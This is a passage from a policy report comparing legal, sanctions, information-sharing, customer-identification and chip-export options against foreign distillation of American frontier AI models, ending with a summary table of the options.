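Keeping a model for internal use protects against distillation better than any form of vetting, because outsiders have no API from which to collect its answers. A capable intelligence service could probably still steal the weights, and may have more reason to try, because a foreign state that wants the model can no longer rent access through a reseller.

A developer that keeps a model internal can use it for its own research and to secure its own software, but nobody else can use it. Outside researchers cannot look for bypasses like the one Amazon found. The executive order of 2 June helps little, because its voluntary review takes place before release and an internal model has no release date. A nationality rule could still disrupt the developer's work, as the June export order did when it covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

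The main danger for everyone else is that a rival reaches the same level independently. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to itself, its partners would not have had those months to fix their software before Zhipu published a model with similar hacking capabilities.

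## Penalties, shared warnings and duties on resellers: the policy options compared

If a developer keeps selling access to its best models, distillers will collect some of their answers, however well the developer guards its accounts and outputs. Lawmakers and companies have therefore proposed punishing distillers, sharing warnings sooner, requiring resellers to identify their customers, and restricting the chips that distillers train on. Most of these ideas are untried against distillers, so the arguments for them rely largely on how distillers have behaved under existing controls.

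### Suing a distiller abroad

A breach of contract is the easiest claim to explain, because whoever opens an account accepts the provider's terms. In 2022 LinkedIn won on such a claim against hiQ Labs, an analytics company that had used false profiles to copy those of LinkedIn members, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment. But hiQ was a Californian company that operated under its own name. A distiller that buys through a proxy reseller may never have accepted the terms, and the provider would have to trace the answers to that distiller. Damages are also hard to prove, because the distiller usually paid for what it took. In the earlier example of 16 million exchanges, the provider would have received about $480,000.

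Computer-misuse law helps more when a distiller returns after the provider has banned it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held a company liable because it kept using Facebook after a written demand to stop. The campaigns against Claude look similar, since new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. Just Security suggests that a computer-misuse charge may fit distillers better than a trade-secret charge because they used fraudulent credentials. The provider would still have to show that the same operator controlled the old and new accounts.

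Trade-secret law is harder to apply. The federal statute treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret but allows reverse engineering, and a distiller who uses false accounts arguably does both. An answer sold to any customer also probably can't be a secret. A provider could reply that the secret is the model's ability as a whole. A federal appeals court accepted a related idea in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Anyone could look up a single insurance quote, but the court found that using a program to collect millions of them might still amount to taking a protected database. The comparison is imperfect, because Compulife's database already existed, while a model writes new text for each request. The trade-secret claim is strongest for the hidden reasoning traces that some of the accused companies allegedly recovered, because providers withhold them from customers.

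Copyright is the weakest of the four claims. American law requires a human author, so text that a model writes by itself has no protection. Even if it did, OpenAI and Anthropic assign any rights they hold in a model's answers to the customer under their terms. American developers also argue, in their defense against authors, that training on copyrighted text is fair use, and a distiller could use the same argument against them.

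A provider that won a lawsuit would still have to collect the damages. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, has more to lose from an American judgment than DeepSeek. Criminal charges would also be hard to enforce, since prosecutors could rarely arrest people in China. Lawsuits seem more useful against the middlemen. Microsoft, for example, could seize the Storm-2139 network's website without collecting damages.

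A trial would also make the provider produce the records behind its accusations and let the accused company answer them. Anthropic and the US agencies have published almost none of these records. A provider may dislike producing them, because other distillers could learn how it catches them. The accused company might also refuse to hand over its training records, and Chinese law restricts sending data to foreign courts.

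Providers can already bring these claims. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies proposed that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms. Without exceptions, such a law would also criminalise university groups that train small models on commercial models' answers.

### The Entity List and Zhipu

The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, a much lower standard than a court would require. Just Security proposes first adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the list. If they continued extracting models, the president would bar American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training and would sanction individual executives, engineers and proxy resellers. The last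 step would block all dealings with the companies.

The Entity List's record is discouraging. The US Commerce Department listed SenseTime in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang and Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Anthropic accuses both companies of distilling Claude in 2026, in Zhipu's case about a year and a half after its listing.

A listing restricts exports, but Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at Commerce, told Fortune that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model" (quoted in Osmonbekov). So a listing makes it harder for a company to buy chips but does little to stop it from using Claude through a reseller. Listed companies can also create new subsidiaries, and some have done so within weeks. Commerce wrote a rule to extend listings automatically to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company, but suspended it until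 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

Zhipu's case is not a fair test of deterrence, though. The government didn't list it for distillation, and Zhipu could not have got off the list by stopping. A company that is still free to buy American chips has more to lose. How much it must stand to lose depends on how likely punishment is:

Penalty needed to deter = gain from distilling ÷ probability of punishment

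If distilled answers save a developer $20 million and it expects a one in five chance of punishment, the penalty has to cost it more than $100 million to deter it. A second listing adds almost no cost for a company already on the list.

No company had been listed over distillation by mid-October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou adds that David Sacks suggested the companies' own defences could reduce the need for the government to act at once.

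Blocking sanctions would go further by freezing a company's American property and forbidding Americans to do business with it, including selling it access to a model. They would also hurt businesses and governments in allied countries that have built Chinese models into their work, and cloud companies there would have to choose between the sanctioned developers and the American market.

Sanctions could also trigger the countermeasures that China's Commerce Ministry threatened in September. American AI companies sell little in China, so Just Security expects Beijing to restrict exports of critical minerals instead. This is a serious threat because the United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Just Security recommends escalating slowly and telling each company what it must do to have the penalties lifted, such as verifiably committing to stop extraction. But providers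 can verify only that they no longer detect a campaign, which could also mean that the campaign is well hidden.

### The sanctions bills

U.S. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on 15 April 2026. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department would have to identify foreign distillers and the businesses that supply them with accounts. The department would publish the distillers' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee of agencies would then have to vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, and the president could block their property, but the bill would not require either penalty.

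The bill covers anyone who, in order to train another model, extracts a closed model's capabilities by evading the owner's access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that forbid such training. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) objects that terms of service are private contracts, which differ between companies and often forbid harmless conduct. The paper would limit the bill to intentional account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract capabilities.

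That change would barely weaken the bill, because nearly all the alleged campaigns used false accounts or evaded a regional block. The clause on terms mainly extends the bill to people who used their own names. A university group in Toronto that trained a small model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, could end up on the public list of attackers, while an American group that did the same could not, because the bill applies only to foreigners. For the same reason, the bill would not have covered xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models. That exemption would give China another example of the double standard it complains about.

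Investigators could infer the purpose of requests from their volume, their coordination and their timing relative to another model's development. But innocent customers' requests can show the same patterns, a problem that also affects the companies' own attributions.

Under the bill as introduced, the Entity List vote must take place within 210 days of enactment, but it covers only extraction that happens after the first assessment, which may take 180 days. If the State Department took the full 180 days, the vote would cover about 30 days of conduct. Blocking sanctions would not have this limit, so the president could still use them to punish earlier campaigns.

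The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In June Huizenga offered the proposal as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with Commerce instead of State responsible for the assessment (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reports, but it may not have adopted Huizenga's amendment. In mid-November Hansen was still urging the government to pass H.R. 8283 in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

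The Senate has a parallel bill, S. 5252, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. Republicans Bill Hagerty and Tim Scott introduced it on 5 August with Democrats Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto, according to Hagerty's office. Its stated purpose matches that of the House bill almost word for word. It went to the Banking Committee, which Scott chairs, so it has a better chance of a hearing than most bills.

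Section 1651 of the Senate's draft of the 2027 defence bill would forbid the Defense Department to buy or use models from ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba. According to Zhou, the ban would also cover models substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation. The ban would reduce what Chinese developers can earn from a copied model, but only from one customer that was unlikely to buy it anyway. It may affect American developers who have trained on Chinese models' answers more. To enforce the rule, the department would need to detect such training, and existing tests for it are unreliable.

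In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the full House's version of the defence bill with a Senate committee's version. Neither H.R. 8283 nor the ban in section 1651 had become law when these accounts were written.

### Sharing warnings

A distiller that one provider blocks can move to another, as Zhipu allegedly did. If the first provider shared the payment details and network addresses it had seen, the second could look for the same operator. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, argues that companies' own defences cannot fully solve this coordination problem. Anthropic made a similar point in October when it asked other providers and cloud companies to adopt defences like its own, because distillers would otherwise move to the company with the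 weakest defences. A warning from another provider could also supply the first known accounts that Khilar's timing method needs to find the rest of a campaign.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share some warnings, but antitrust law may limit how far they can go. Competitors who agree on which customers to refuse may break the law, and a provider could use the arrangement to shut out a smaller rival. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. But they had technical data about attacks in mind, and it is less clear how far their reasoning covers information about customers who pay for a model's answers.

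Companies can reduce the legal risk by sharing evidence and deciding separately what to do about it. This also protects honest customers. Suppose a business uses three providers, each of which wrongly bans 0.1 per cent of honest accounts. If each provider decides independently, the business would lose all three in about one case in a billion. If every ban automatically applied everywhere, it would lose all three whenever any provider made a mistake:

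1 − 0.999³ ≈ 0.3 per cent, or about one business in 330

A business that loses every frontier model at once also needs somewhere to appeal, and none of the proposals provides for that.

H.R. 8283 would set up a voluntary, confidential channel through the Commerce Department. The government could then combine companies' records with intelligence, and companies would not have to deal with each other directly. But the clause that creates the channel contains no antitrust exemption, so companies that wanted to keep exchanging information among themselves would gain little legal certainty.

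Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides are sponsoring a separate bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). It would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from legitimate sharing between open models.

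Harrigan thinks China deliberately stays six to twelve months behind American companies and distils their models for 5 to 10 per cent of what those companies spend. He gave no source for that figure. The House committees' November report describes Chinese developers as running heavy losses with state support, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China is saving money.

Voluntary guidance will not deter distillers, and a provider that earns money from suspicious customers can ignore it. The guidance would mostly help smaller providers, which cannot afford a team like Anthropic's. An agreed definition might be more useful than the guidance, because courts, sanctions officials and companies currently use different definitions. The bill was new in October and has not become law.

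In their November report, the House committees recommend sharing threat information and strengthening defences (recommendation C, about five pages) and imposing costs on illicit extraction (recommendation D, about one page). Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations in total. None has legal force unless Congress or an agency acts on it. In an earlier report, the Select Committee on China was blunter, asking that the Commerce Department "treat model extraction as industrial espionage", according to The Edge Singapore.

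### Who must identify the customer

Anthropic can check customers who buy from it directly, but much of its traffic comes through cloud platforms, aggregators and resellers. A know-your-customer duty would require these businesses to identify their customers. They could then give the developer each customer's identity or just a fixed label. The label would let the developer see that 40 requests came from the same customer without learning who it was.

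The Commerce Department proposed something similar for cloud computing in January 2024. The rule would have required American providers of rented computing power, and their foreign resellers, to verify foreign customers' identities and report when a foreigner trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without making the rule final, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement on his first day back. The identity checks were based on an older order from his first term, which did not depend on the revoked one. Because the proposal covered computing power, it was better suited to detecting someone who trained a student model on American chips than someone who collected a teacher model's answers.

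A duty to check every customer would shut out many honest users. In the earlier example, a provider had 9,975,000 honest accounts, and one honest user in 20 refused or failed an identity check. Checking everyone would exclude almost 500,000 honest users, compared with about 5,000 if the provider checked only the accounts its detector flagged. Many of those excluded would be people in allied countries who lack the right documents, or people with good reason not to give a company a scan of their face.

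Exempting small customers would not help much. An account in Alibaba's alleged spring campaign made an average of 26 exchanges a day. At 2,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, it would have spent:

26 × 2,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.78 a day, or about $23 a month

A threshold of $100 a month would exempt most hobbyists, but also most of a distiller's accounts. A reseller that buys access in bulk from a cloud platform would exceed any such threshold, so the duty makes more sense for resellers than for every customer.

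Identity checks may also cost distillers more than the size of a single campaign suggests. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that the company was closing "millions of accounts per week" that facilitated distillation. At $30 per bought identity, a million accounts would cost $30 million a week, which no plausible campaign could afford. If Chhabra's figure is right, most of those accounts cannot have used bought identities. But Anthropic reported only tens of thousands of bans in October, so the two figures probably measure different things.

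The duty would be hardest to enforce on the Chinese "transfer stations", which operate outside American law and are often run by people with no verifiable identity. H.R. 8283 would let the government act against foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to get round a location block, even if their customers distilled nothing. A reseller that served only students in Beijing could therefore qualify. The bill exempts services that only disguise a user's location so that people in China can use the internet for free expression. Sanctions require a name and property to freeze, however, and transfer stations often provide neither. American suppliers can still cut them off if supply contracts require every buyer to disclose resale.

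### Do chip limits restrict distillation, or does distillation weaken them?

Anthropic argues that limits on chip exports also limit distillation, since a company needs computing power to train on the answers it collects. Its head of policy, Sarah Heck, asked Congress to respond to Alibaba's alleged campaign with controls on "advanced American compute". FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for H.R. 8283, instead describes distillation as a loophole that lets China get around chip controls by copying American models rather than training its own. Just Security also argues that distillation undermines the controls.

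Anthropic's argument requires that developers need scarce chips to benefit from a teacher model's answers, while FDD Action's requires that those answers replace computing power that developers would otherwise need. Both conditions can be true at once. Suppose a Chinese developer has 100 units of computing power and a chip restriction cuts that to 50. The table shows how much computing power the developer would need to get equally good results without distillation.

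| Chips available | No distillation | Distillation saves 30% of the computing | Distillation adds a fixed 43 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 100 | 143 | 143 |
| 50 units | 50 | 71 | 93 |

If distillation saves a fixed share of the computing, halving a developer's chips also halves the benefit of distillation, from 43 units to 21. Anthropic is right in that case, but so is FDD Action, because the developer still gets the results of 71 units from 50. If distillation adds a fixed amount, the restriction does not reduce that benefit, and only FDD Action's argument holds.

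The experiments offer some support for each case. The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the earlier cost example would take about 254,000 chip-hours. A developer with 1,000 chips could finish in 11 days, so chip limits would barely restrict distillation on that scale. They matter more when a developer trains a much larger student or follows distillation with long reinforcement learning. They also make it harder to serve the finished model to customers, whether or not its developer used distillation.

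Chhabra estimates that the United States leads by six to nine months and would have led by 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. By that estimate, distillation narrowed the lead by three to 12 months. Seth does not report how Chhabra reached the estimate, and Anthropic has an interest in a large figure. But a large figure is also awkward for Anthropic's argument, because it implies that Chinese developers gained a lot from distillation while the chip controls were already in force.

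Washington has been inconsistent on chips. In January 2026 it made some advanced Nvidia and AMD chips easier to sell to Chinese companies by reviewing each sale instead of presuming denial. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule targets something China needs, since the committee's April report had found that weak domestic chips left the country dependent on foreign cloud computing. It restricts the chips a distiller could use for training, but not the distiller's access to Claude or GPT.

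Tighter chip limits would probably increase attempts at distillation, because a teacher model's answers are more valuable when chips are scarce. They also do nothing about a student model whose weights are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are easier to control than answers, because few companies make them and a shipment is harder to disguise than a request. The burden falls mainly on chipmakers and on data centres in allied and neutral countries, and hardly at all on the online shop's developer.

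### The options side by side

A provider or government might want to stop extraction, make it more expensive or prove that it happened, and the policy options differ in how well they serve each aim. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Option | Stopping extraction | Raising its cost | Proving it afterwards | Burden on honest users and allies | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
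| Private lawsuits | Weak, except against middlemen | Weak if the distiller has no assets within reach | Strong if the case reaches trial | Low | Available, but the law is unsettled |
| Entity List | Weak, as Zhipu's case suggests | Moderate for companies not yet listed | None, because the standard of proof is low | Low at first, higher if China retaliates | Available; no listing over distillation by mid-October |
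| Blocking sanctions | Moderate for direct sales, weak through resellers | Potentially high | Weak without published evidence | High for allied businesses and cloud companies | Available; two bills pending |
| Defence procurement ban | None | Low | None; needs better tests | Moderate for American developers who use Chinese models | In the Senate's draft defence bill |
| Sharing evidence between companies | Moderate | Moderate, because switching providers gets harder | Moderate, if each finding is independent | Low if each company decides separately | Under way; antitrust rules unclear |
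| NIST guidance | Weak | Low | Some help from a common definition | Low | Bill introduced in October |
| Identity checks for every customer | Weak against bought identities | Moderate if providers detect distillers quickly | Weak | Very high | No general legal duty |
| Identity duties for clouds and resellers | Moderate in America, weak in China | Moderate | Moderate, because more traffic has a known source | Moderate | 2024 cloud proposal not finalised under Biden |
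| Chip limits | None | Moderate for large students, low for small ones | None | Low for users, higher for chipmakers and foreign data centres | New rule on remote use issued in November |
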